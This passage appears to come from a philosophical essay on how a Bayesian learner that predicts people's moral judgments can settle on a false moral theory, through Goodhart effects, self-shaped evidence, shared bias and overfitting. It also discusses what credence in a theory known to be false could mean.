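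Theories can also disagree about extreme options because of a simpler statistical effect. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) points out that the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the very best. It explains this with a model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. For every ten people four standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are about 500 at three. The ten will probably be close to average in conscientiousness, but some of the 500 will be exceptionally conscientious, so the richest person probably comes from the larger group. Similarly, the option that scores highest on a false theory is unlikely to score highest on the true one, even if the two scores correlate strongly.

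This doesn't necessarily make the false theory a bad guide. Lewis adds that the option you estimate to be best is still the best one to choose, since you don't know which of the lower-scoring options is really better. In his model, the most intelligent people are still richer than average. A learner in a comparable position would miss the best option but still choose a good one.

Moral theories may diverge more sharply than this. Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, argues that people fit their moral systems to the same ordinary cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, so the systems agree there. He doubts whether correlated scores are the right comparison, because a utilitarian might consider a universe full of euphoric nervous tissue the best outcome, while a religious believer would find it abominable, not second best. Alexander compares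 the systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a stretch of track before running to opposite ends of the map, so a passenger who has only travelled on the shared stretch can't tell which line the train is on.

### Choosing the maximum

In the helping example of the previous section, a slightly wrong weight changed the verdict only when the options were nearly equal in value. This is a case of a general result. Suppose the false theory and the true one score every option within δ of each other, in the same units. The false theory can then underrate the best option by at most δ and overrate the chosen one by at most δ, so regret is at most 2δ. The chosen act may still change completely. A charity that values two programmes at 51 and 49 points per pound gives its whole budget to the first. If the true values are the other way round, it should have given everything to the second,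 but it loses only 2 points per pound.

The guarantee requires the theories to be close on every option. They may be close on ordinary options while a small difference between them becomes enormous on others. Consider a critical-level view, which counts a person's welfare only to the extent that it exceeds some positive level, and counts any shortfall as a loss. If the level is 2, adding one person with a welfare of 50 is worth 48, against 50 on the total view. Few everyday judgments would reveal the difference. Now suppose a learner that accepts the total view can create either 10 million people with a welfare of 100 or 10 billion with a welfare of 1.5:

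Total view: 1 billion against 15 billion

Critical-level view: 0.98 billion against −5 billion

The learner creates the larger population. If the critical-level view is true, the regret is nearly 6 billion units. A difference of 2 units per person adds up to a difference of 20 billion units in the score of one option.

A maximiser also finds mistakes that are rare among the options. Suppose a theory scores 999 of 1,000 options correctly, all between 0 and 0.9, but gives the last, a disaster, a score of 1. Someone who picks at random will choose the disaster once in a thousand times, while a maximiser, who always picks the highest score, will choose it every time. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) warn in *Mismatched No More* that a reinforcement learning agent may seek out the small fraction of situations in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong.

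How much harm this does depends on how the theory's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write

M = G + ξ

where M is the score that someone maximises, G is the true value and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For the moral learner, M is an option's score on the KL-closest theory and G is its score on the true one.

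If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves, maximising M is nearly harmless. With a correlation of 0.9 between M and G, an option's true value is on average 81% as far above the mean as its score suggests, however high the score. The correlation among the top-scoring options does fall towards zero, but very slowly. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, however, M and G can become negatively correlated among the top options, and further maximising then reduces the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with such thick-tailed discrepancies it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the options than

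√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the overall correlation. For a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve instead, their analysis implies that with a correlation of 0.99 a learner could select roughly the top one in 50 billion before the relationship weakened seriously. A learner therefore needs to know how often its theory is wildly wrong, and a high average correlation doesn't tell it that.

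These thresholds assume that the discrepancy is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If the true value and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, maximising the score still raises the true value without limit, provided the true value varies more than the discrepancy does. But they also construct an example in which large discrepancies occur mainly where the true value is low, so that maximising the score drives the true value to its minimum.

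A moral theory that leaves out something important could easily produce this pattern, because it would overrate the options that sacrifice what it leaves out. Suppose the true value of a society is its happiness multiplied by its freedom, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and that freedom is close to 0.9 in every familiar society. A theory based only on happiness will rank these societies almost perfectly. But it will also rank a society with happiness 1 and freedom 0.05 above one with happiness 0.9 and freedom 0.9, even though the first has a true value of 0.05 and the second 0.81.

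Moorhouse and MacAskill use a model of this form to show how a single flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. If value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each factor averages 0.5 but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03. Multiplying the factors is an assumption, and one flaw would do much less damage on a theory that adds them. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures with negative value, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. If such futures are possible, following a theory that ignores one factor can lead to a future worse than one with no value at all.

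### When the learner's choices shape the evidence

So far the mix of cases has been fixed, but a learner's own decisions can change which cases it meets. A teacher who praises good work and criticises bad work will tend to see results fall after praise and rise after criticism, because unusually good or bad performances are usually followed by more ordinary ones. The teacher may conclude that criticism works and praise does harm. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) lists this among many economic examples of people who use a false model to learn from the results of their own actions.

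They prove that the learner's beliefs eventually concentrate on the candidates that minimise a weighted divergence,

Σ σ(x) · D(x)

where σ(x) is the share of the time that the learner has taken action x so far, and D(x) is the candidate's divergence for the outcomes that follow x. The learner's beliefs determine its actions, the actions determine the weights, and the weights determine which candidate is closest.

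The learner in the lying example could be an adviser whom people consult before deciding whether to lie. If it acts on A, it sees the original mix of cases, and A is closest. If it acts on B, people who want to praise a disappointing present learn not to ask, and these cases fall from 4% of its work to 0.5%. B's divergence then drops to 0.0088 nats while A's stays at 0.0176, so B is closest. Each theory predicts better in the circumstances that acting on it creates. A learner that starts with either theory will therefore find that the evidence supports it, although A leads to far more harm.

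Acting on a theory can also produce evidence against it. If acting on A brought in more doctors, and acting on B brought in more people with presents, the learner could switch between the two theories forever. Esponda and colleagues show that the share of time spent on each action may settle even when the actions themselves never do, though they also give examples in which the share doesn't settle.

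*Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) describes a seller that can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average demand is 42 − 4 × price, so the low price brings in 68 on average and the high price only 20. The seller's candidates all underestimate both numbers in the demand formula. The best of them predicts 40 − (10/3) × price, which makes the two prices look equally profitable. Suppose the seller now admits some slightly different candidates. If it has charged the low price 35 times out of 36, it has mostly seen demand higher than expected. The new best-fitting candidate therefore has a higher starting level of demand, and the seller wrongly switches to the high price. If it has charged the high price more often, the main surprise is how strongly customers react to price. The best-fitting candidate then has a steeper slope, and the seller correctly chooses the low price.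 The seller's choice thus depends on its past behaviour, even though the market and the available candidates are the same in both cases.

A better fit can therefore lead to a worse act. In another example from Fudenberg and Lanzani, a worker chooses an effort level of 3, 4 or 5. The best level is 4, because a much higher tax rate applies above a certain income. A worker who thinks the tax rate is constant chooses 5. A more flexible theory, on which the rate can rise with income, fits the worker's records better. But those records come from incomes close to the point where the higher rate begins, so a worker who adopts this theory overestimates how steeply taxes rise at every income. The worker then cuts effort to 3 and is worse off than before.

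A theory can predict everything the learner observes and still be wrong about acts the learner never tries. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that another theory cannot then replace it by fitting better, because it already fits all the observations. A moral learner that never considers breaking a promise, and never asks anyone about it, may predict every case it meets correctly and still have no evidence about when breaking a promise is right.

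### Would better-chosen cases solve the problem?

In all these examples the learner has too little evidence about the cases that matter, so an obvious remedy is to collect more. This works very well in the lying example. If the learner chooses its questions so that 40% are about doctors, 10% about presents and the rest about selfish lies, A's divergence becomes 0.703 nats and B's becomes 0.176. Ten judgments then typically favour B by 195 to 1, the same ratio by which a hundred random ones favoured A. The learner could also keep the original cases and weight them by their stakes.

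Fudenberg and Lanzani's results give the reply some support. They argue that when people have different preferences and so act differently, their combined evidence covers the effects of several actions, and a change of theory is less likely to make things worse. A closed group of similar people is more likely to keep a false belief. By the same reasoning, a moral learner that hears from doctors, soldiers and parents is more likely to notice where its theory fails than one that hears only from its friends.

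The learner has to decide which cases are grave before it knows which theory is true. According to A, the doctor's lie is a harmless kindness, so a learner that already trusts A has no reason to ask more about it. The learner could instead ask about any case in which its candidate theories disagree and the stakes are high under at least one of them. This would pick out the doctor's lie as long as B was still on the list and the theories' stakes were comparable. It would not reveal a danger that is missing from all the candidates. For example, if every theory on the list gave no weight to freedom, the happy society's lack of it would not count as a harm under any of them.

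Better-chosen cases also can't make a false theory true. A learner who adopts B will still condemn harmless kindness. That mistake is minor here, but sometimes both candidates make serious ones. Adding comparisons at +50 to a questionnaire full of comparisons at +90 might move a learner from the total view to the average view, and the learner would then misjudge cases it used to get right. The wider evidence would show that neither view fits, which is useful to know, but updating would still push the learner towards one of them.

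If people tell the learner that its top-scoring option is a disaster, it can correct the score and move to the next option, which may be overrated too. If ten of a thousand options are overrated, at most ten corrections are needed, provided the learner asks before it acts. This procedure is less reassuring when the learner can keep inventing new options, or when its actions change the people who judge them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang criticise testing algorithms on fixed datasets for this reason. In their simulation, a system's recommendations alter the user's preferences, and maximising the measure can harm the goal. A test on old data would not reveal that harm.

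For extreme cases, the learner would have to rely on hypothetical questions, since nobody has yet had to choose between populations of billions or design beings in permanent bliss. If most people judged these cases correctly, a few hundred well-chosen questions could teach the learner what millions of ordinary ones could not. But that assumption is much harder to accept here than in cases about presents and doctors. Alexander says his own intuitions follow several moral systems at once, so when the systems diverge he finds every option repugnant.

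## What if the judgments being predicted are themselves mistaken?

In the lying example, most people judged every case correctly, so well-chosen cases could lead the learner to the better theory. They can't do this when most people make the same mistake. Suppose a town diverts a river for its own use, and farms downstream dry up. The diversion is wrong, but most of the people the learner asks depend on the diverted water, and 70% of respondents call the diversion permissible.

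The learner has two candidates, one that permits the diversion and one that forbids it. Its error model assumes that each person independently gets the moral facts wrong 30% of the time, whatever those facts are. The permissive theory therefore predicts that 70% of people will call the diversion permissible. This is exactly right, so its divergence is zero. The true theory predicts 30%, and its divergence is

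0.7 · ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.7) = 0.593 − 0.254 = 0.339 nats

After 20 judgments, typically 14 "permissible" and 6 "wrong", the odds favour the false theory by about 880 to 1. A learner that began 99% confident in the true theory would have 10% credence in it. After 100 judgments, the odds are typically about 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.

The true theory loses even though it was on the list, because the error model leaves out the bias. KL divergence compares a theory's predictions with people's judgments, and the moral facts don't appear in the formula. If the diversion were permissible and 30% of people condemned it through carelessness, every number above would be the same.

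The false theory would still be an excellent guide for a politician deciding whether to campaign for the diversion, if the campaign's success depended only on what people say. But a learner that used the theory to decide whether to divert the river would ruin the farmers.

### Bias and noise can fit equally well

Suppose the learner switches to an error model that allows for bias. Two-thirds of the people it asks use the water, and the new model assumes they will call the diversion permissible whether or not it is wrong. The other third judge correctly 90% of the time. If the diversion is wrong, the share of "permissible" answers should be 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.1, or 70%. The true theory now fits as well as the false one did with random error. Unless the learner can tell who uses the water, further answers will never change the odds between these two explanations.

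Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares moral inquiry to drawing a curve through scattered points. The points correspond to moral judgments, the curve to a moral theory, and the error model describes how far the points tend to stray from the curve. We can only use the judgments to test the theory and the error model together.

When two pairs fit equally well, the prior decides between them. Suppose the learner starts with 50% credence that the diversion is wrong. Independently of this, it has 10% credence that people are biased in the way just described and 90% credence that they err at random. It then has four hypotheses:

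Permissible, random error: credence 0.45, predicts 70% "permissible"

Wrong, random error: credence 0.45, predicts 30%

Permissible, bias: credence 0.05, predicts 97%

Wrong, bias: credence 0.05, predicts 70%

Enough answers will eliminate the two hypotheses that don't predict 70%. The other two keep their original ratio of 9 to 1, so the learner ends with 10% credence that the diversion is wrong. This is the credence it gave to bias before it asked anyone. If it had started with 60% credence in bias, it would have ended with 60% credence that the diversion is wrong.

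The same tie can arise without a bias model. If the rate of random error can take any value, the true theory with an error rate of 70% makes the same prediction as the permissive theory with an error rate of 30%. Most learners would rule out the higher rate by assuming that people are right more often than not. This assumption is false here, though it is usually sensible, and it leads them to choose the false theory.

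### Intuitions as data

The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, takes Hanson's comparison literally, treating moral intuitions as data and moral theories as hypotheses about what lies behind them. His main advice is to rely more on our priors the more error we expect in the data. A single mismatch would refute a theory if God had dictated the answers, but if they came from a device that displayed "6" whatever it measured, we could rely only on our priors.

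If errors are random and occur at rate e, each judgment multiplies or divides the odds between two opposed theories by (1 − e)/e. This factor is 19 when e is 5%, 2.3 when it is 30% and 1.2 when it is 45%. For a learner that expected errors 45% of the time, the 20 answers about the river would favour the false theory by only 5 to 1, instead of 880 to 1.

But expecting more random error only slows the learner down. A thousand answers in the same proportions would still overwhelm any ordinary prior. Beckstead uses two compasses to explain why correlated errors are different. The first swings at random around true north. The second is a copy that swings at random around a single reading taken from the first. Suppose that every error of up to 90 degrees either way is equally likely. The average of 100 readings from the first compass will typically be within about 5 degrees of north. The average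 of 100 readings from the copy will be close to the reading it was based on, which is typically about 50 degrees off, and taking more readings will only bring the average closer to that wrong direction.

How much several counterexamples count against a theory depends on whether the intuitions behind them could all be mistaken for the same reason. Suppose five intuitions conflict with a theory, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If the errors are independent, the five together multiply the odds against the theory by 4^5, or 1,024. If all five concern similar cases and a single bias would explain them all, they multiply the odds by only 4, the same as one intuition would. Beckstead therefore thinks that a few counterexamples are weak evidence against a theory that otherwise does well, and that counterexamples of several different kinds are much stronger evidence.

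Beckstead makes an exception for some cases. Suppose that in one world some people suffer greatly, and that another world contains the same people plus many more who suffer slightly less. On the average view, the second world is better because average suffering is lower. Beckstead considers this enough to reject the average view in most circumstances. Its supporters usually had happy populations in mind and didn't intend this result, and almost everyone is confident that adding miserable lives is bad.

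His evidence that moral errors are correlated comes partly from history. People in the past were confident and wrong about slaves, women, religious dissidents and many others, and he infers that we probably make similar mistakes. If a learner had surveyed the free citizens of a slave-owning society, the KL-closest theory might well have been one that permits slavery, and surveying more of them wouldn't have helped. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that some deeply held moral beliefs may come from heuristics, mental shortcuts that sometimes produce mistakes, which would be another source of shared error.

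One objection is that past moral errors came from ignorance of non-moral facts that we have since learned. Beckstead replies that people often reach moral judgments emotionally and justify them afterwards, so when one excuse fails they find another. They may also fail to absorb facts that are easy to look up. He reports that typical Americans believe that about 20% of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, when the real figure is below 1%. He admits that his replies are speculative, but the argument needs only modest support because the river example shows how much damage a single shared bias can do.

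Relying more on priors helps only if the priors are less biased than the intuitions. Beckstead counts background theories, standards such as simplicity, and basic hunches about which theories are plausible as priors. He doesn't try to say which hunches are rationally acceptable. Someone who grew up in the town might have a strong hunch that a community may use whatever water flows through it, and giving that hunch more weight would make the bias worse.

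### Which intuitions should the learner discount?

A learner could try to remove the biased judgments instead of trusting all of them less. Hanson suggests two signs that a strong, clear intuition may be mistaken. One is that its origin depends heavily on historical accident. If you learned that researchers had planted odd moral intuitions in people at random, and that yours was one of them, you would trust it less. The other is a hidden bias towards oneself or one's group, as when slaveholders sincerely believed that slaves couldn't manage freedom and that slavery protected them from it.

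Hanson applies these signs to medicine. He suggests that our ancestors cared for sick allies partly to show loyalty, which would explain why people feel so strongly about providing care but rarely check whether it works. He proposes to give intuitions about health care little weight, find principles that fit our other intuitions, and apply those principles to health care. The resulting theory will tend to be simpler because it no longer has to fit the suspect intuitions. But the case for discounting these intuitions is fairly weak. Hanson concedes that no overall account of how human health care evolved is widely accepted, and he draws his two signs from a quick survey of six philosophers without defending them further.

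Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, gives more general rules for screening intuitions. He advises philosophers to look for a large set of intuitions that fit together, and to distrust any that are peculiar to one culture, favour behaviour that helps people reproduce, or favour the person who has them. The last rule works well in the river example. If the learner ignores everyone who uses the water, 90% of the remaining people call the diversion wrong. Even under the original model of random error, ten of their answers, nine of them "wrong", favour the true theory by 880 to 1, the same ratio by which twenty unscreened answers favoured the false theory.

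Critics doubt that anyone can identify biases without making moral assumptions. Huemer quotes Sharon Street, who argues that if illegitimate influences have contaminated our evaluative judgments, we can assess them only by using other contaminated judgments. Huemer observes that Peter Singer and Peter Unger, two critics of common moral intuitions, depend on intuitions themselves. Singer says that people wrongly care less about a starving child far away than about a child drowning nearby, but this is a bias only if distance doesn't matter morally.

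Huemer gives two replies. First, intuitions can support one another even if most of them are false. Suppose six witnesses to a robbery, who have had no chance to confer, report the getaway car's number plate. Two give the same number, and the other four each give a different one. The shared number is almost certainly right, because the chance that two of six people would pick the same wrong number at random is about one in 145 million. Similarly, true intuitions should fit together, while false ones should conflict with them and with each other.

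This reply works for scattered errors but not for shared ones. People who depend on the same river are more like witnesses who agreed on a story beforehand. The largest group of judgments that fit together may be the biased one, as it is in the river example.

Huemer's other reply, which deals with shared errors, is that evidence can undermine an intuition without supporting the opposite view. If natural selection would have made parents feel special obligations to their children whether or not such obligations exist, the feeling is no evidence that they do. In Bayesian terms, the feeling is equally probable under both theories, so it leaves the learner's odds unchanged.

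This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it requires the learner to know when a judgment is insensitive to the moral facts. In the river example, it assumes that people who use the water would approve of the diversion whether or not it was right. A defender of the town could answer that these people understand how badly they need the water, and that the others condemn the diversion because they resent the town. Discounting the resentful answers would then leave the town's supporters in the majority. Psychologists might show that people's interests affect their answers, but this alone wouldn't show which group's answers track the moral facts.

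Huemer's rules might also leave too little to build a theory on. He especially trusts formal intuitions, such as the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. He thinks these intuitions are unlikely to come from emotion, culture or evolution, but says they can't generate a moral theory by themselves.

A general moral principle can count against a theory even if the theory fits common opinion. Suppose one act takes a unit of welfare from Ann and gives Ben two, while another takes a unit from Ben and gives Ann two. Many people believe that it can be wrong to harm someone even to produce a slightly greater benefit for someone else, so each act might be wrong by itself. Together, though, the acts leave Ann and Ben each one unit better off. If two acts that are each wrong are also wrong together, we must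 either deny that each act is wrong or accept that it is wrong to do both, even though this benefits both people. Huemer notes several ways to defend the common belief and leaves the question open. A learner that only had to predict judgments about cases would have no reason to raise it.

Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, raises a deeper problem for treating judgments about cases as evidence. Most people think that eating fish is permissible and that causing unnecessary pain is wrong. If these judgments were ordinary evidence, they would count against biologists' claim that fish feel pain, but it seems absurd to cite them in a dispute about whether fish feel pain. Barber rejects the reply that moral judgments are simply weak evidence. He concludes that people who believe in moral facts should start from general theory rather than from judgments about cases. If he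 is right, the learner needs a different source of moral evidence, although his argument doesn't show which general theory to start from.

### Overfitting is a different problem

A theory can also fit people's mistakes because it is too flexible. Beckstead describes a complicated curve that passes through every point in a sample but usually predicts new points worse than a simpler curve would. This is overfitting, and more data can fix it because a large sample resembles the population it comes from. Overfitting can keep a learner from finding the KL-closest theory, but under misspecification even that theory can be a bad guide.

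Suppose a theory has a separate clause for each kind of broken promise, and each clause follows the majority of the people the learner asks. Suppose also that breaking any of these promises is wrong, and that 80% of people recognise this. If the learner asks three people about each kind, the majority will be mistaken about 10% of the time, so about one clause in ten will wrongly make an exception. If it asks 25 people about each kind, the majority will be mistaken about 0.04% of the time, and almost all of these exceptions will disappear.

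In the river case, 70% of people are mistaken, so the same method of taking the majority judgment gives the wrong answer 78% of the time with a sample of three people and 98% of the time with a sample of 25. The larger sample removes most of the random errors that occasionally led the learner to the truth.

One of Powers's examples of moral overfitting comes from Kant, who held that we must treat all people as ends and never merely as means, but also accepted that husbands were superior to wives. A philosopher could reconcile these views by adding an exception to the principle to match the common opinion of the time. Powers objects that such an exception is arbitrary, that we learn little from a theory that can fit any judgment, and that the exception may spread, for instance to unequal pay. The exception also makes mistaken judgments harder to detect, because the theory no longer conflicts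 with them.

These are good reasons to be suspicious of the exception, but more data wouldn't have removed it. Kant's contemporaries largely shared the opinion, so surveying more of them would have made the exception look better supported. A simpler theory would have helped only because it was too rigid to fit a widespread bias. In other cases the rigid theory could itself be biased, as when a rule about property ignores people who depend on a river.

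Powers's examples from the trolley problem are closer to overfitting in the statistical sense. Philosophers have asked whether a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and have revised their principles to fit increasingly elaborate versions of the case. In one version, a tractor also threatens the five and stops only because the trolley hits the one person. Few people have firm opinions about such cases, so a principle that fits every reported verdict may be fitting noise in those verdicts.

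Scientists often test for overfitting by setting some data aside and checking whether a model predicts them. Powers doubts that this would work in ethics, since it isn't clear which judgments to set aside or whether there are enough good ones to spare. The test also wouldn't detect shared bias. A theory that permits the diversion will predict the judgments set aside as well as those the learner used, because both come from the same people.

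Powers also doesn't think it helps to tell philosophers to fit only correct judgments, since this amounts to telling them to get better at ethics. She instead suggests prioritizing cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation, such as cases of harming one person to save many. This would keep strange cases from distorting a theory. But the river case is simple and realistic, so it would easily pass this test, and most people would still judge it wrongly.

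### If judgments settle what is right

All of this assumes that there are moral facts people can be mistaken about. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts, and some of them may find the KL-closest theory much more attractive.

In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao asks whether moral anti-realists have any reason to prefer a simple moral theory to one that fits their intuitions. He uses "anti-realist" to cover both error theorists, who hold that all moral claims are untrue, and non-cognitivists, who hold that moral claims express attitudes instead of describing facts. People who think moral truths exist but depend on human minds count as realists in his sense.

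According to Zhao, realists can accept a theory that fits our judgments less well if it is simpler, because a simple theory may be more likely to be true. If two students hand in identical essays, they are much more likely to have worked together than to have chosen the same words independently. Now suppose ten kinds of act are all wrong. If each could independently have been right or wrong, there are 1,024 possible patterns. If a single feature makes acts wrong, and there are 20 features it might be, there are at most 20. The actual pattern is then about 50 times as probable on the unified theory. If intuitions are often mistaken, this advantage can outweigh some conflicts with them. The exact figure assumes that all the patterns are equally likely, which a realist who starts with firm views about promises and injuries wouldn't accept.

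Anti-realists can't use this argument, since they don't think a simple theory is more likely to match the moral facts. Zhao considers other reasons they might give for preferring simple theories. A simple theory might be easier to use, but people judge most everyday cases without effort, while utilitarianism can require long calculations. Fairness might forbid distinctions we can't explain, but every theory must leave at least one distinction unexplained. Some philosophers just like unified theories, but it would be strange to condemn people because of a taste they don't share. Zhao concludes that if realism is false, moral philosophy may have to leave our moral judgments roughly as they are.

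On this view, fitting people's intuitions is much closer to the point of having a moral theory. If a learner disagreed with nearly everyone about the river, it couldn't be because the learner had detected a fact they had missed. Huemer, a realist, similarly argues that anti-realists can't call an attitude a bias that leads away from moral truth, and he sees this as a reason to think realists are better placed to revise common opinion. Beckstead adds that it counts against a view if it can't make sense of past moral errors.

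Non-cognitivists may also have trouble being Bayesian learners. Zhao reports Michael Smith's argument that disapproval varies only in strength, which already represents how wrong we think an act is. That seems to leave nothing to represent how confident we are that it is wrong. Others have proposed that confidence corresponds to a lack of ambivalence, but Zhao sees no clear reason why ambivalence should follow Bayes' rule. Without credences in moral theories, non-cognitivists would have no posterior that could settle on the KL-closest one.

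Even someone who rejects moral facts must decide which judgments matter. Zhao notes that people tend to call a policy safe when told it has a 90% chance of success, and risky when told it has a 10% chance of failure. A theory that predicts both answers gives inconsistent advice about the same policy. If the standard is instead what people would judge with full information and after long reflection, prediction is the right kind of test, but the theory must predict those judgments rather than the ones in the learner's survey.

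This can reverse the result in the river example. Suppose 80% of people would condemn the diversion after visiting the farms and reflecting on what they saw. The permissive theory then has a divergence of 0.534 nats from these considered judgments, and the theory that forbids the diversion has a divergence of only 0.026. The learner could try to collect such judgments by taking people to see the farms before it asks them. But if Beckstead is right that people replace one excuse with another, many of those who use the water will find a new reason to keep it after the visit.

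## What does high credence in a theory known to be false justify?

In the lying example, a thousand judgments typically brought the odds on theory A to about 8 × 10²² to 1. If credence measures how likely a theory is to be true, a learner with these odds should be almost certain of A. But if the learner knew from the start that neither A nor B could be right, because the ethics of lying is more complicated than either rule, it is unclear what the odds mean or why anyone should act on them.

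### Why a false theory should get no credence

Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, points out that this learner is breaking the ordinary rules of probability. Those rules require it to give probability 0 to any theory it knows is false, which here means every candidate. No evidence can change this, because Bayes' rule updates a credence by multiplying it, and 0 multiplied by anything is 0. The learner must therefore either break the rules or exclude every theory before it hears any judgments.

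Scientists are often in the same position. Vassend mentions linguists who draw family trees of languages in which a language splits in two instantly and the two halves stay separate forever. The linguists know this is false, but they still use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each tree is. The earlier justification of Bayes' rule, that it minimises a certain sum, determines which numbers they should calculate but doesn't explain what a credence of 0.99 in a false tree means.

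Vassend rejects the obvious reply that the credence belongs to a different claim, such as "A is the best of the candidates", which can be true even if A is false. Vassend's objection is that Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Theory A, with its error model, implies that 90% of people will excuse the white lie about the present, but the claim that A is the best candidate implies no such number, since A could be the best whether 60% or 99% of people excused the lie.

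Vassend makes the same objection to the statistician Stephen Walker, who suggested that the prior should describe which candidate is likely to have the smallest divergence from the actual distribution. The prior would then be about one set of claims and the predictions would come from another, so Bayes' rule couldn't combine them. He also considers a proposal to treat models as neither true nor false and to give odds instead of probabilities, but odds of 5 to 1 between two such models are no easier to understand than probabilities.

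### The probability of being closest

Vassend's solution keeps the theories and their predictions but changes what the credence means. On his verisimilitude interpretation, a credence of 0.9 in A is a 90% probability that A is closer to the truth than any other candidate, by some chosen measure of closeness. The idea that some false claims are closer to the truth than others is familiar. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who says the solar system has nine planets is wrong but not far off, since it has eight.

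The rules of probability then need only a small change. Except when theories tie, credences add up to 1 because one candidate has to be closest, even if none is true. If the learner knows that two theories are tied for closest, the new rules give each a probability of 1.

This interpretation seems to suit a learner whose credence ends up on the KL-closest theory. But until the learner has a lot of evidence, its credence in a theory can be far from the probability that the theory is closest. In the running example, one theory predicts that 80% of people will judge an act wrong, and the other predicts 10%. The 80% theory is closer if the actual share is above 42%. Suppose the learner knows that the share is either 50% or 30%, with equal probability. It asks ten people, and five judge the act wrong. That result is 2.4 times as probable if the share is 50%, so the probability that the 80% theory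 is closest should rise from 50% to 71%. If the learner instead applies Bayes' rule to the two theories' predictions, its credence in the 80% theory rises from 50% to 95%.

Vassend allows for this possibility. His article deals with a learner's initial credences, and he says that on his interpretation it may sometimes be rational to update them by a rule other than Bayes' rule, because the usual arguments for Bayes' rule assume that credence is about truth. In *A Verisimilitude Framework for Inductive Inference, With an Application to Phylogenetics*, Vassend (2018) similarly objects that Bayesians and their likelihoodist rivals both seem to assume that inquiry always aims at truth rather than closeness to it.

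More evidence would eventually correct the error in the running example, but only because the learner there measures closeness by KL divergence. In the lying example, B is much closer to the truth than A as measured by regret, but more evidence still drives the credence in A towards 1. So that credence can't be the probability that A has the lower regret.

### Supposing that one candidate is true

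Sprenger (2017), in *Conditional Degree of Belief*, argues that all probabilities in Bayesian inference depend on a supposition. On this account, a credence of 0.9 in A means that the learner is 90% confident of A on the supposition that one of its candidates is true. The learner can suppose this while knowing that every candidate is false, just as a football fan can be 90% confident that the home team would have won a match that never took place. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, bases the account on a proposal by Frank Ramsey and applies it to idealised scientific models.

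Vassend evaluates these suppositions using a method from the philosopher David Lewis. According to Lewis, to find out what would have happened if there had been no storm, we should consider the possible world without a storm that is most similar to ours. Likewise, the moral learner should consider the world most similar to ours in which one of its candidates is true, and ask which one is true there.

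Vassend argues that this amounts to asking which candidate is closest to the truth. If we can rank worlds by their similarity to ours, we can rank each theory by the nearest world in which it is true. If we start with a ranking of theories, we can rank each world by whichever of its true theories ranks highest. Either way, the candidate closest to the truth is the one that is true in the nearest world where any candidate is true. His interpretation and Sprenger's therefore give a theory the same probability, provided the two rankings correspond.

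In *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, Niiniluoto (2021) thinks that Vassend is basically right about this, but that the technical details need elaboration and correction. He recommends the tools in his own book, *Truthlikeness*. One gap in the details is that Vassend ranks each world by the candidates that are true in it, so his method gives the actual world no rank when every candidate is false. We have to put it at the top separately.

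Philosophers who study truthlikeness also use expected closeness to the truth as an alternative to the probability of being closest. *Successful science without miracles* describes a measure that gives a theory a score of 1 if it is the complete truth about its subject. We usually don't know a theory's score, but we can estimate it by its expected value given the evidence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the truth is close to a welfare theory and a 40% chance that it is close to a rights theory. In either case, the theory close to the truth scores 0.9, the other scores 0.1, and a compromise scores 0.8. The welfare theory has a 60% chance of being closest, but its expected score is only 0.58. The compromise has the highest expected score, but Vassend's rules give it zero probability because it is not the closest theory in either case. To calculate expected scores, however, the learner needs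 probabilities for the possible truths, including those that are not on its list.

In *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, Dethier (2023) objects that Sprenger's account relies on an ambiguity between hypothetical and subjunctive suppositions. Someone who sees a wet street might conclude that it has rained. If they suppose hypothetically that it did not rain, they will look for another explanation of the water, such as a burst pipe. If they suppose subjunctively that it had not rained, they will expect the street to have been dry. Similarly, a learner that supposes hypothetically that utilitarianism is true keeps the judgments it has collected and tries to explain why so many of them conflict with the theory. If it supposes this subjunctively, it has to ask whether people would have judged differently.

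Moral theories create another difficulty for the subjunctive version. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise: if torturing someone for fun is wrong, it is wrong in every possible world. If they are right, a false moral theory is true in no possible world, so there is no nearest world in which one of the candidates is true. Vassend's translation would then fail unless we could also rank impossible worlds. His own interpretation doesn't have this problem, because a theory can be close to the truth even if it couldn't have been true.

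### Closest for what purpose?

Vassend uses tropical storms to show that closeness depends on the purpose. An unknown curve relates a storm's maximum wind speed to its minimum air pressure. Suppose the learner considers only straight lines and knows that none of them is correct. The learner also knows the wind speed at one pressure and that wind speed changes only slowly with pressure.

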